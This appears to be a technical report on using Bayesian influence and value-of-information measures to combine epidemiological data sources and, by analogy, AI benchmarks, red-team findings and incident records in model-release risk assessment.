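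The steep fall in prevalence at Dwaleni after 2004 had almost no effect on the estimates, though someone looking at a plot of the raw data might have picked out that clinic instead. Dwaleni contributed 238 tests, compared with an average of about 695 per clinic.

Parsons and Bao conclude that anyone checking data quality should start with the three surprising clinics. They do not report how often such ratios would occur by chance, which depends on how closely the 20 estimates move together. If the estimates moved perfectly together, a ratio of at least 2.40 would occur 12% of the time, and about two clinics in 17 would reach it even if nothing were wrong with their data. If the estimates moved independently, it would occur less than once in a thousand times. The actual probability is somewhere in between, because the estimates share a trend. An assessor with harm rates for ten related domains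 would have the same problem.

### Eight kinds of source in Ukraine

The Ukrainian data are more like an AI assessor's data, because the sources are of different types and all of them may be biased. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for combining multiple data sources* (Parsons, Niu and Bao, 2020) describes the evidence, which covers 27 cities between 2007 and 2015.

Seven of the eight kinds of source use the multiplier method. Analysts divide the number of drug users in some subgroup, such as the patients of a treatment programme, by the share of surveyed drug users who say they belong to it. If a programme has 500 patients and 10% of the drug users surveyed attend it, the estimate is 5,000 drug users. For the eighth kind, the network scale-up method, analysts ask members of the public how many drug users they know.

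The multiplier method gives too low an estimate if people in treatment are easier to find for a survey, because the share of respondents in treatment is then too high. The model therefore includes a bias for each kind of source, constant from year to year, and estimates it by comparing the sources with one another. These comparisons can reveal only relative bias. The network estimates were about 3.4 times as high as the multiplier estimates on average, but the data don't show which method is closer to the truth, so Parsons and colleagues assume that the two methods err by equal factors in opposite directions.

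For the influence analysis, Parsons and colleagues used an earlier version of this model and removed each kind of source in turn. The most problematic source was a count of people who had taken rapid HIV tests from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The average share of drug users in this group rose from 0.27 in 2010 to 0.51 in 2015, the largest change in any group. The 2015 survey may have covered more organisations than the 2010 one, but they could not confirm this. If the count and the survey question did not change in the same way, the estimate would jump, and a model with a constant bias for each source would treat the jump as a real change in drug use.

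With the NGO data included, estimated drug use rose sharply in 2014 and 2015, which the other sources did not suggest. As mentioned earlier, two stable sources, covering people on substitution therapy and people in drug treatment programmes, looked surprising until the analysts removed the NGO data.

Two sources had almost no influence in any year, and each had only one year of data. They were stays in drug treatment facilities (2015) and registrations for HIV prevention services (2010). When a source has an unknown bias and only one year of data, the model cannot distinguish a large number of drug users from a large bias. If the bias is constant, a second year of data at least shows whether drug use rose or fell, because the bias cancels out of the change between the years.

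This makes the NGO problem hard to fix. The natural solution, treating the 2010 and 2015 data as two sources with separate biases, would leave each source covering a single year. Parsons and colleagues point out that the effect would be similar to deleting the NGO data altogether. An assessor who decides that a benchmark changed too much between versions to count as one source faces the same loss.

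The results also depend on the target quantity. When the target was the bias of the network method, substitution therapy had by far the largest influence of the multiplier sources and a ratio of 1.76, which 16% of simulated data sets would have exceeded. The influence of substitution therapy on the average bias of the multiplier method was unsurprising. The network survey had a ratio of only 0.04 for its own bias, because the prior for that bias was so vague that the expected shift was much larger than the actual one. A very low ratio may therefore come from a vague prior and doesn't necessarily mean that the sources agree.

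Finally, Parsons and colleagues divided the same data by city. Most cities were consistent with the others, but Kherson and Chernivtsi had about three times their expected influence. Both showed a spike in 2013 that disappeared the next year. All the 2013 data came from one kind of source, a count of people who had taken part in earlier surveys, which seems to have been wrong in those two cities. Removing whole kinds of source would not have shown which cities had the problem. An AI assessor could likewise divide the evidence by type of harm as well as by test.

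### Buying more of a doubtful source

Parsons and colleagues also calculated the prospective value of each source if it were the only one collected in all 27 cities in a future year. More NGO data had the highest value. Data from a wholly new subgroup had the lowest, because its bias would be unknown and no other source would cover the same year for comparison. This low value is partly a result of collecting only one source. The new subgroup would be worth more if the budget also paid for a familiar source in the same year.

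The recommendation to collect more NGO data is harder to accept because the calculation relies on the NGO bias being constant, which the 2015 data put in doubt.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 on a log scale before the new data. Sampling error adds 0.1 to the variance of a new NGO reading, and the remaining uncertainty about the NGO bias adds another 0.1, so the reading's prospective value is 1 / 1.2 = 0.83. For a new source with the same sampling error and a bias variance of 0.5, the value is 1 / 1.6 = 0.63. The jump from 0.27 to 0.51 is 0.64 on the log scale. If the NGO bias could shift by about that much again, its variance would increase by 0.64², or about 0.4, and the NGO reading's value would fall to 0.63, the same as the new source's.

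In the companion paper, Parsons and colleagues simulated data in which the average bias of the multiplier method changed from year to year, then fitted the model that assumes this bias is constant. The estimates were right on average, and their errors hardly grew until the standard deviation of the yearly changes passed 0.4 on the log scale. A jump of 0.64 is above that level. The comparison is rough, though, because the simulation shifted all the multiplier sources together and because some of the rise in the NGO share may have been real.

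Parsons and colleagues also argue for collecting more NGO data because it could help explain the inconsistency. This is a good reason, but the prospective value does not account for it, because it measures only the expected improvement in the estimate of drug use under a model that assumes no inconsistency. Comparing the definitions used in 2010 and 2015 might also explain the inconsistency for much less money than another survey in 27 cities.

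For the calculated value to reflect the doubt, the analyst would have to include it in the model, for example by assigning a probability to a change of definition. Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for data of uncertain relevance, where the analyst gives the data set an unknown weight and calculates the value of learning that weight.

### Undiagnosed HIV in London

The study by Jackson and colleagues shows that an assumption can reverse a ranking of data sources. They wanted to know how many men who have sex with men in London had undiagnosed HIV in 2012, and which of two surveys would be more useful to extend. The clinic survey had tested 85 men who attended sexual health clinics and found 4 infections. The venue survey had tested 945 men at selected venues, only some of whom attended clinics.

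Jackson and colleagues also had a registry of 35,121 clinic visitors. About 4,700 of them had no earlier diagnosis and went untested, because nobody offered them a test or they refused one. To use the registry, the researchers had to make strong assumptions about these men. They assumed that prevalence among men who were not offered a test was between about 0.5 and 1.5 times that among tested men, and that prevalence among men who refused was higher than among tested men but no more than 15%.

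They then repeated the analysis without the assumptions, so that only the clinic survey gave direct information on undiagnosed infection among clinic visitors. These are the figures from the published version of 2019, which differ slightly from those in the 2017 preprint:

| | With the strong assumptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of men | 804 | 5,149 |
| Standard deviation now | 320 | 3,280 |
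| After 1,000 more venue records | 279 | About 3,276 |
| After 500 more clinic records | Almost no change | 2,184 |

With the assumptions, the registry already gives a precise estimate for clinic visitors. The main uncertainty is about men who do not visit clinics, and the venue survey reduces this by comparing the two groups. Without the assumptions, the estimate for clinic visitors depends on 4 infections among 85 men, and the estimate for everyone else is a multiple of it, so more clinic records help far more than anything else.

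Jackson and colleagues found that the venue survey would reduce the variance by about the same absolute amount in both analyses, and the 3,276 in the table follows from that. This reduction is substantial when the standard deviation is 320 but negligible when it is 3,280.

The assumptions change the best budget just as much. Each clinic participant cost about £17. Jackson and colleagues supposed that a funder without the strong assumptions would pay £5,000 to cut the standard deviation by 500, and calculated that the best number of extra participants was 166. It was 315 at twice that price and 81 at half. If the funder accepts the strong assumptions and pays the same price per unit of variance, removing all the remaining uncertainty would be worth only about £170, the cost of ten participants.

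By this measure, the assumptions are more valuable than any amount of clinic data, because they lower the standard deviation from 3,280 to 320, while an unlimited clinic survey would lower it only to 1,801. But the assumptions are opinions about men whom nobody tested, and if they are wrong, the estimate of 804 is precise and far too low. Similarly, if an AI assessor assumed that a model behaves in use as it does in tests, more incident data would seem to add little value, even though it could show that the assumption is false.

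### Missing checks and later work

None of these studies compared its ranking of sources with a known truth or followed a budget to see whether the recommended data improved the next estimate. Parsons and Bao did not report what anyone found at the FLAS clinic. Jackson and colleagues mentioned that refitting the model without an existing data set could show funders what past data had been worth, but they did not do it.

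The companion paper on Ukraine comes closest to a test, but it tests the estimates rather than the rankings. Parsons and colleagues left out one city at a time and predicted its data from the rest. Their 95% intervals contained 96% of the network estimates, which is about right, but 99% of the multiplier estimates, so the model seems to overstate the errors of the multiplier sources. Overstated errors make surprise ratios too low. In the influence analysis, the ratios averaged 0.59 for one target, the average bias of the multiplier method, which fits this pattern. A real conflict between those sources could therefore have gone unnoticed.

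A simulation could test the rankings directly. The analyst would choose a true θ, generate data for every source, and compare each source's retrospective value with how much the source actually reduced the loss. If the data came from the same model used for the analysis, the simulation would test only the arithmetic, so the analyst would have to generate them from a different model, such as one in which a source changes its definition halfway through.

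Since 2020, the prospective measure seems to have attracted much more interest than the retrospective value or the surprise ratio. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021) provides software and worked examples for public-health researchers, including one that compares the value of collecting biased and unbiased evidence. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* (2025) values 24 possible designs for a trial of an online weight-maintenance programme, which differ in sample size, length of follow-up and who can take part. *Informing Health Economic Decisions* (Mohammed, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, applies value-of-information analysis to the data that researchers use to calibrate health-economic models.

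## One model for benchmarks, red-team reports and incidents

The analysts in Ukraine could turn every source into an estimate of the same quantity, the number of people who inject drugs. An AI assessor might have a benchmark score of 60%, a report of four successful attacks and a file of seven incidents. These figures measure different things, so the assessor cannot yet calculate how much any of them changed the conclusion.

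Before calculating any source's influence, the assessor has to choose a target quantity and link every source to it. An average of the scores isn't enough, because dropping one benchmark may change the average by three points without anyone knowing how much that change matters. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, which reported many measurements of biological capability without translating them into real-world risk.

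### Choosing the target

Suppose the assessor is worried about cyberattacks. Let $\theta_m$ be the natural logarithm of the expected number of serious cyber incidents per year caused by AI model *m*. A value of 0 then means one incident a year, and 1 means about 2.7.

The definition needs a threshold for "serious", such as a loss of more than $1 million. It also needs a baseline for "because of", since some attackers would have succeeded with an older model or with no AI at all. The assessor must also specify the safeguards. If the developer can add safeguards as part of the release decision, θ must be able to change with that choice.

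### An observation model for each source

An observation model describes how θ produces the records in a source. It needs a link that converts θ into the kind of result the source records, sampling noise that shrinks as the source grows, and a source bias that stays the same however often someone repeats the source. A simple version looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Benchmark:}\quad & S_m \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_m), \qquad \log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = \alpha + \beta(\theta_m + b_B)\\
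\text{Red team:}\quad & K_m \sim \text{Poisson}\big(\kappa\, h\, e^{\theta_m + b_R}\big)\\
\text{Incidents:}\quad & N_m \sim \text{Poisson}\big(t\, e^{\theta_m + b_I}\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

$S_m$ is the number of tasks solved out of *n*, $K_m$ is the number of successful attacks found in *h* hours, and $N_m$ is the number of incidents recorded in *t* years. The constants α and β convert harm into a score, and κ is the number of successful attacks per hour the assessor would expect for a model with θ = 0. The three *b* terms are the source biases.

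The incident bias, $b_I$, is the natural logarithm of the fraction of serious incidents that reach the records. If one in five does, $b_I$ is about −1.6. The red-team bias reflects how the testers' skill and persistence compare with those of real attackers. The benchmark bias is the error in the assessor's conversion from scores to harm.

Suppose the assessor judges that a score of 50% corresponds to one serious incident a year, so α = 0, and sets β at 0.5. An AI model that solves 24 of 40 tasks then gives a reading of 0.81, or about 2.2 incidents a year. The sampling variance of that reading is 0.42. If the conversion bias has a variance of 1, the total error variance is 1.42. A benchmark with ten times as many tasks would reduce the sampling variance to 0.04 but the total only to 1.04, because extra tasks don't reduce the conversion bias.

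A constant bias also covers only conversion errors that are the same at every θ. If β is wrong, the error changes with θ, so a conversion that works for today's models may be badly wrong for more capable ones.

### Earlier AI models as the repeated cases

Before release, a new AI model has no incident records from public use. The assessor can still learn about the source biases from earlier models that went through the same benchmarks and red-team exercises and now have incident records. These earlier models correspond to the cities and years in Ukraine.

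Parsons and colleagues modelled the multiplier method as having an average bias, with variation between sites and subgroups. The same structure suits AI evaluation. All benchmarks may share an error because none involves a real victim, each benchmark may also have its own error, and each AI model may depart from the usual relationship between scores and harm. For example, a model with unusually strong safeguards could score as well as its predecessor on a capability test but cause much less harm.

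However, an assessor has far fewer repeated cases than in Ukraine, and may have only five comparable AI models, all from one developer. Suppose the gap between the benchmark and incident readings varies from model to model with a variance of 0.4. An estimate of the average gap from five earlier models has a variance of 0.08, so the assessor's prediction of the gap for the next model has a variance of 0.48. Fifty earlier models would reduce this only to 0.41, because the next model's gap will still deviate from the average.

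### What the data can reveal about a bias

As in Ukraine, comparing sources shows only the difference between their biases. If the benchmark always gives a higher reading than the incident records, the benchmark may exaggerate the harm or the records may miss some of it.

Suppose that, for every earlier AI model, the benchmark reading is 1.0 above the incident reading, and that the sampling noise is small enough to ignore. If the assessor has no other information about θ, and both biases have normal priors with mean 0 and variances $v_B$ and $v_I$, the best estimate of the benchmark's bias is

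$$E[b_B \mid \text{gap}] = \text{gap} \times \frac{v_B}{v_B + v_I}$$

The priors therefore determine how the gap is divided. The table applies three sets of priors to one released model with a benchmark reading of 2.0 and an incident reading of 1.0. The last two columns describe how the benchmark influences the estimate of θ for that model.

| Prior belief | $v_B$ | $v_I$ | Estimated benchmark bias | Serious incidents per year | Prospective value | Surprise ratio |
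|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal doubt about both | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| Incident records are better | 0.25 + 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Benchmark is better | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 2.025 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the benchmark's variance of 2.25 consists of 0.25 for ordinary error and 2.00 for doubt about the conversion from scores to harm. The two sources' variances sum to 2.5 in every row, so all three sets of priors predict gaps of the same size and fit the data equally well. Data from more earlier models would not help the assessor choose among the three sets. From the second row to the third, the estimated harm more than doubles and the benchmark's prospective value becomes 81 times as high. The surprise ratio does not reflect these differences, because it depends only on the size of the gap and the sum of the variances.

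The Ukrainian estimates have the same weakness, because the analysts split the gap equally between the two methods. With that split, *A Bayesian hierarchical modeling approach to combining multiple data sources* (2020) estimates the average bias of the multiplier method at −0.61 on the log scale, with a 95% interval from −0.93 to −0.27. If the network survey were exactly right, the multiplier bias would be about −1.22 and the true number of drug users would be 1.8 times the published estimate. The interval does not account for this possibility because it was calculated assuming an equal split.

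The assessor could calculate each source's bias if the true outcome were known. Suppose investigators traced every serious attack linked to the released model and found three a year, which is 1.1 on the log scale. The benchmark's bias would be 0.9 and the incident records' bias −0.1. If those biases stayed constant, the assessor could apply them to the next model. Without a known outcome, the assessor should repeat the influence analysis with several priors and report any changes in the ranking of sources.

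### Missing and selected results

The observation models above assume that the assessor sees whatever each source produced. Often some results are missing, and what matters is why.

Statisticians call missing data ignorable if the chance that a result is missing depends only on things the analyst has recorded, and if the process that removes results shares no unknowns with the quantities of interest. The analyst can then fit the statistical model to the remaining data as usual. If an evaluator runs out of money and skips half the tasks at random, the gap is ignorable. It is also ignorable if the evaluator skips the tasks labelled "hard", provided the statistical model accounts for difficulty. An evaluator may even choose each new task based on earlier results, as long as those results are in the data set.

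A missing result is not ignorable if the chance of seeing it depends on the result itself. In the earlier release example, the prior probability that θ is high is 20%, and the red-team exercise has an 80% chance of producing a serious finding if θ is high and a 10% chance if it is not. Suppose the developer runs the exercise and publishes only clean results. Silence then means there was a serious finding, so the correct probability that θ is high is the 67% calculated earlier. An assessor who treats the exercise as missing data would wrongly stay at 20%. If there was only a 50% chance that the developer ran the exercise, silence is weaker evidence, and the probability is 29%.

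Published results can mislead as well. Suppose a developer runs three equally good benchmarks of 40 tasks, each with the sampling variance of 0.42 from the earlier example, and publishes only the lowest score. On average, that reading is about 0.55 too low, which understates the harm by around 40%. An assessor who knows about the selection can correct for it by replacing the usual probability density of the reading, $f(y\mid\theta)$, with the density of the lowest of three:

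$$3\, f(y\mid\theta)\,\big[1-F(y\mid\theta)\big]^2$$

where $F(y\mid\theta)$ is the probability of a reading below *y*. An assessor who does not know how many benchmarks the developer ran has to put a prior on that number, and the published score alone contains little information about it.

Cybercrime data have this problem with reports from both attackers and victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) points out that attackers usually reveal only their successes, while victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations and cannot report attacks they never detected.

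### SaferAI's risk models

The closest existing work to a joint model comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It began with a pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, which covered a single step of one attack. In this step, a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company needs working malware. The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had solved these tasks in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

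Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked. The remaining experts still disagreed widely.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to whole attacks. It calculates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. Values for attacks without AI come from historical data and expert review. Experts then estimate how each factor would change with AI models at different benchmark scores. In principle, red-team exercises, trials with human participants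 and incident reports could also help estimate the factors.

The cyber report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues applies this method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It uses the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Each scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables leading into it. The network starts with the benchmark score and ends with the damage.

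Expert judgement was hard to collect. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each made up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, across ten factors and five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different expert personas.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, expected harm oddly fell when attackers gained access to the AI models of October 2025, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper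 tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

Murray and colleagues also examined which factors drive the uncertainty, using Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how much the distribution of total damage changes, on average, when one learns the true value of a factor. They found that no single factor explained the uncertainty and concluded that all four contribute similarly. That conclusion goes further than the finding, because several factors can matter without mattering equally. In the human study, participants disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and disagreement grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task.

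The delta index resembles a prospective value, but it measures the value of knowing a factor perfectly, and an assessor can get only imperfect data about that factor. The index also has no loss function, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge would change a release decision.

### A retrospective calculation with an existing model

No published study appears to have calculated retrospective values or surprise ratios for AI evaluation data. SaferAI's networks contain much of what such a study would need, because an analyst can remove a benchmark by replacing its known score with a probability distribution over possible scores.

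In a small example using the midpoints of the pilot's two ranges, the malware step succeeds 32.5% of the time with an AI model at the old level and 52.5% of the time with one that solves the hardest tasks. If, before testing a new model, the assessor gives a 20% probability to the higher level and 80% to the old one, the expected success rate is 36.5%. Under squared error, the benchmark's prospective value is then 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 16² = 64 squared percentage points.

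If the new model solves the hardest tasks, the estimate rises by 16 points, the retrospective value is 256 and the surprise ratio is 4. If it does not, the estimate falls by 4 points, the retrospective value is 16 and the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 4 is not alarming here, because the assessor had given it a one-in-five chance.

This calculation accounts for the chance that the score is surprising, but not for the chance that the experts' conversion from scores to success rates is wrong. If the true rate for the most capable models is 35%, both values are far too high, and no benchmark result would reveal the error. SaferAI's network represents doubt about the conversion through the spread of the experts' estimates. It has no separate term for source bias that incident data from earlier AI models could correct.

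The target also differs from what an assessor would need. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the probability of access as safeguards improve. Red-team results would be the natural evidence for that factor.

### Risk bands and models of scores

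Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight, traces the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because AI has too little history for exact probabilities. Assessors consider benchmark results, red-team findings and theoretical arguments together, then record their reasons for each band.

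This reflects weak evidence more accurately, but it makes a source's influence difficult to measure. No formula can show what the assessor would have concluded without the red-team report, so someone else, preferably a person who has never seen the report, would have to repeat the judgement without it. Bands also hide moderate shifts, so a source that triples the estimated harm may appear to have had no influence because the estimate stays in the same band.

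Statisticians have made more progress on the sampling noise in benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation scores. These models group tasks into categories, such as coding and reasoning, and use each group's results to inform the estimates for the others, especially when data are scarce.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its success rates at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A simple average over all the answers would be about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model instead put overall performance midway between the two rates.

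Another example used 11,650 attempts at the 165 tasks in GAIA. On most tasks, the AI models either always succeeded or always failed. Repeating such a task ten times reveals little about performance on other tasks, so an analyst who treats every attempt as independent will greatly understate the sampling noise. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared four methods and found that hierarchical models produced the most stable estimates on an agentic benchmark.

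These models estimate performance on tests, not harm. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and even that population may not resemble what users ask. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) criticises HiBayES for leaving out actual patterns of use, and weights each type of task by its share of real use. With the two success rates above, the overall success rate would be 54% for a user who spends 80% of the time on coding and 77% for one who spends 20%.

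They also replace the single prior with a set of plausible priors and report the range of answers, which is useful when the data cannot determine the sources' biases. But their method assumes each task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents that carry memory between tasks. Failure also differs from harm, since an AI model can fail often without hurting anyone.

### What experts consider unsolved

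*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. It calls for risk models that combine experiments, historical incidents and expert judgement, but describes how to select and combine them as an open problem. Bayes' rule can combine these sources once each has an observation model. But for AI, the data help estimate sampling noise and some differences between the sources' biases, while estimates of the links to harm and the overall level of bias still rest mostly on judgement.

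Another problem is that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each step's success probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If the five probabilities are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one underlying capability makes them all high or all low together, it succeeds about 16% of the time. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing all the factors in each simulation from the same expert, but this captures only the correlations that the expert's estimates imply.

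Modelling every connection quickly becomes impractical. Ten parameters have 45 pairs, and the workshop participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile with such sparse data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network that includes defences as well as attacks. Its size raises the same concern, since a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 separate probabilities.

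The participants also worried that the results would be hard to check. The catastrophes the models describe have not happened, and reports of smaller incidents often conflict on the damage and omit AI's role. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out how they would have done without it.

Part of a risk model may still be testable. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants access to an AI model and compare their success at a task with that of participants without access. Jackson, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to the risk model. A trial of the malware step, for example, could show whether an AI model that solves the hardest Cybench tasks raises novices' success rate by as much as the experts predicted, though it would not show how many criminals would try.

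## How the release decision determines what a test is worth

A risk model can give the assessor a probability of serious harm, but the assessor still has to decide whether to release the AI model. Parsons and Bao defined their measures for any loss function, but both of their worked examples use squared error, which gives some value to every shift in the estimate. In a release decision, a shift has value only if it is large enough to change whether the assessor releases the model.

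*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who notices findings that an imaging model misses. These findings may change the estimated probability of disease without changing the decision to admit or discharge the patient. The paper proves that, for a finite set of actions, the value of the radiologist's opinion equals the expected regret from keeping the old action after hearing it. In this report's terms, the regret is the retrospective value and its average is the prospective value. In a trial on chest X-rays, the rewards attached to each action determined whether the readers' extra predictive skill had any value.

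### Two tests that catch half of unsafe models

Suppose that releasing an unsafe AI model costs $100 million, releasing a safe one costs nothing, and delaying release costs $1 million whether or not the model is safe. Releasing is then the better choice if the probability that the model is unsafe is below 1%. If the existing evidence puts that probability at 0.2%, releasing has an expected loss of $0.2 million, compared with $1 million for delaying, so the assessor should release.

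An assessor who knew for certain which models were unsafe would delay only those, at an expected cost of 0.002. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.198, and Jackson and colleagues explain that no new information can be worth more than that. The $320,000 benchmark sweep described earlier would cost more than it could be worth for this decision.

Test A catches half of unsafe models and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. It raises an alarm 5.09% of the time, made up of 0.1% for unsafe models and 4.99% for safe ones. After an alarm, the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.1 / 5.09 = 1.96%, so the assessor delays. The value of the test is the harm it prevents minus the cost of the delays:

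$$100 \times 0.001 - 1 \times 0.0509 = 0.049$$

That is about $49,000.

Test B also catches half of unsafe models, but it raises a false alarm for 20% of safe ones. An alarm raises the probability that a model is unsafe to only 0.5%, so the assessor releases the model whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. Delaying after every alarm would be worse than ignoring the test, because the delays would add 0.201 in losses and prevent only 0.1 of harm. If value were measured by squared error in the estimated probability instead, test B would still have 13% of test A's prospective value.

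An alarm can change the action here only if it is at least five times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. The ratio is 10 for test A and 2.5 for test B, so only test A's alarm can change it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about attack success rates. An attack method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones gives no evidence about which kind the tester is facing. When release is the default, only a test that can "rule in" serious risks can change the decision. The funder Open Philanthropy asked in 2025 for benchmarks of this kind, on which a strong performance would be compelling evidence of danger.

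A test that is worthless alone may be useful in combination with another. Suppose the assessor has two tests like B with independent errors. The two raise an alarm together in about 4% of cases. When they do, the probability that the model is unsafe is 1.2%, which is enough to justify a delay. The pair is worth about $10,000.

### A useful test usually earns nothing

Test A comes back clean 95% of the time. The assessor then releases the model, as they would have done without the test, so the retrospective value is zero. After an alarm, release would have an expected loss of 1.965 and delay has a loss of 1, so the assessor delays and the retrospective value is 0.965. Dividing this by the prospective value of 0.049 gives a surprise ratio of about 20.

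The ratio still averages 1, since it is zero 94.9% of the time and 19.6 the other 5.1%. Parsons and Bao read a ratio above 1 as a sign that the source was more influential than expected, but the assessor learns nothing from that reading here, because the ratio can take only two values and the higher one is 1 divided by the probability of an alarm. In the normal model, a ratio of 19.6 would occur about once in 100,000 assessments, whereas test A produces it about once in 20. The ratio is also the same for correct and false alarms, and 98% of test A's alarms are false.

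Over ten similar releases, there is a 59% chance that test A never raises an alarm. Its total retrospective value would then be zero, the same as test B's. An assessor who cut the lowest-ranked tests would drop test A, even though it is worth $49,000 per release. Parsons and colleagues advise that such sources usually need no follow-up, which is sensible when checking data quality but not when deciding which safety tests to stop buying.

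Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023) discuss the same problem in ecology. In *Beyond expected values*, they examine a test for disease at a site where conservationists might release frogs. The test adds about 10 frogs to the expected population but has a 40% chance of changing nothing. They point out that people may judge such a test "worthless" in retrospect, and they propose reporting the probability of a low-value result for decision-makers who want to avoid one. Test A would do badly on that measure because it has a 95% chance of changing nothing. However, a cautious AI assessor presumably worries more about releasing an unsafe model than about wasting a test fee, and dropping test A would make an unsafe release more likely.

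A test can also have zero retrospective value when it raises an alarm. Suppose the assessor has two tests like A with independent errors, and both raise an alarm. The probability that the model is unsafe is now 16.7%. Removing either one alone would lower it to 1.96%, and the assessor would still delay, so each test has a retrospective value of zero. Together, though, the two tests reduced the expected loss by 15.7. An assessor should therefore measure the value of agreeing tests by removing them as a group as well as one at a time.

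The credit also depends on the default action. If the probability based on the existing evidence had been 1.5%, the assessor would have planned to delay, and a clean result from test A would have lowered it to 0.8% and allowed release. The test would then be worth 0.193, about four times as much as before, and the credit would come from its clean results, which occur 94% of the time. Two developers could use the same test equally well, yet their records would make it look useless for the one that releases unless there is an alarm and useful for the one that waits for a clean result.

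### Crediting a test that stays quiet

The simplest solution is to use the prospective value when setting a budget. If test A costs less than $49,000, the assessor should keep buying it, even if it has never found a problem. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experiments with digital products, recommends giving each evaluation a clear role, such as guarding against rare but damaging failures. The number of launches such a test has blocked is a poor measure of its value, because the failures it guards against are rare.

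The weakness of this solution is that the prospective value depends on the assumed catch rate, which a run of clean results hardly tests. If test A caught only 10% of unsafe models, it would raise an alarm 5.01% of the time instead of 5.09%, because nearly all its alarms are false. Even a record of a hundred releases would be too short to show the difference. But an alarm would raise the probability that a model is unsafe to only 0.4%, and an assessor who kept delaying after alarms would lose $30,000 per release on average.

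The assessor can check the catch rate by planting known faults. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that if a control catches all of 59 planted attempts at abuse, its catch rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Catching all of 29 attempts is enough to show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence. These figures apply only to the mix of attempts that the testers planted, so they are little guide to kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

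Another solution is to score a test by how much it changed the estimated risk. A clean result from test A lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 0.2% to 0.105%, a reduction of almost half. Squared error in the probability itself would give this result a surprise ratio of only 0.05, because a fall of 0.1 percentage points is tiny compared with the rise after an alarm. Kaur instead measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A clean result provides 0.93 bits of evidence from test A and 0.68 from test B.

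This score gives test B credit for results that could not have changed the decision. It is useful for recording what assessors learned about the risk, but assessors with a limited budget should choose between the tests by their prospective value.

### The losses change the ranking

Test A can never be worth less than test B, because it catches as many unsafe models with fewer false alarms. Most choices between tests are harder. Suppose test C catches 90% of unsafe models, with the same 20% false alarm rate as test B. The table shows what each test is worth if the prior probability that the model is unsafe is 0.2% and the loss from delay is 1.

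| Loss from releasing an unsafe model | Release is best below | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.249 | 0.099 | 0.339 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.599 |

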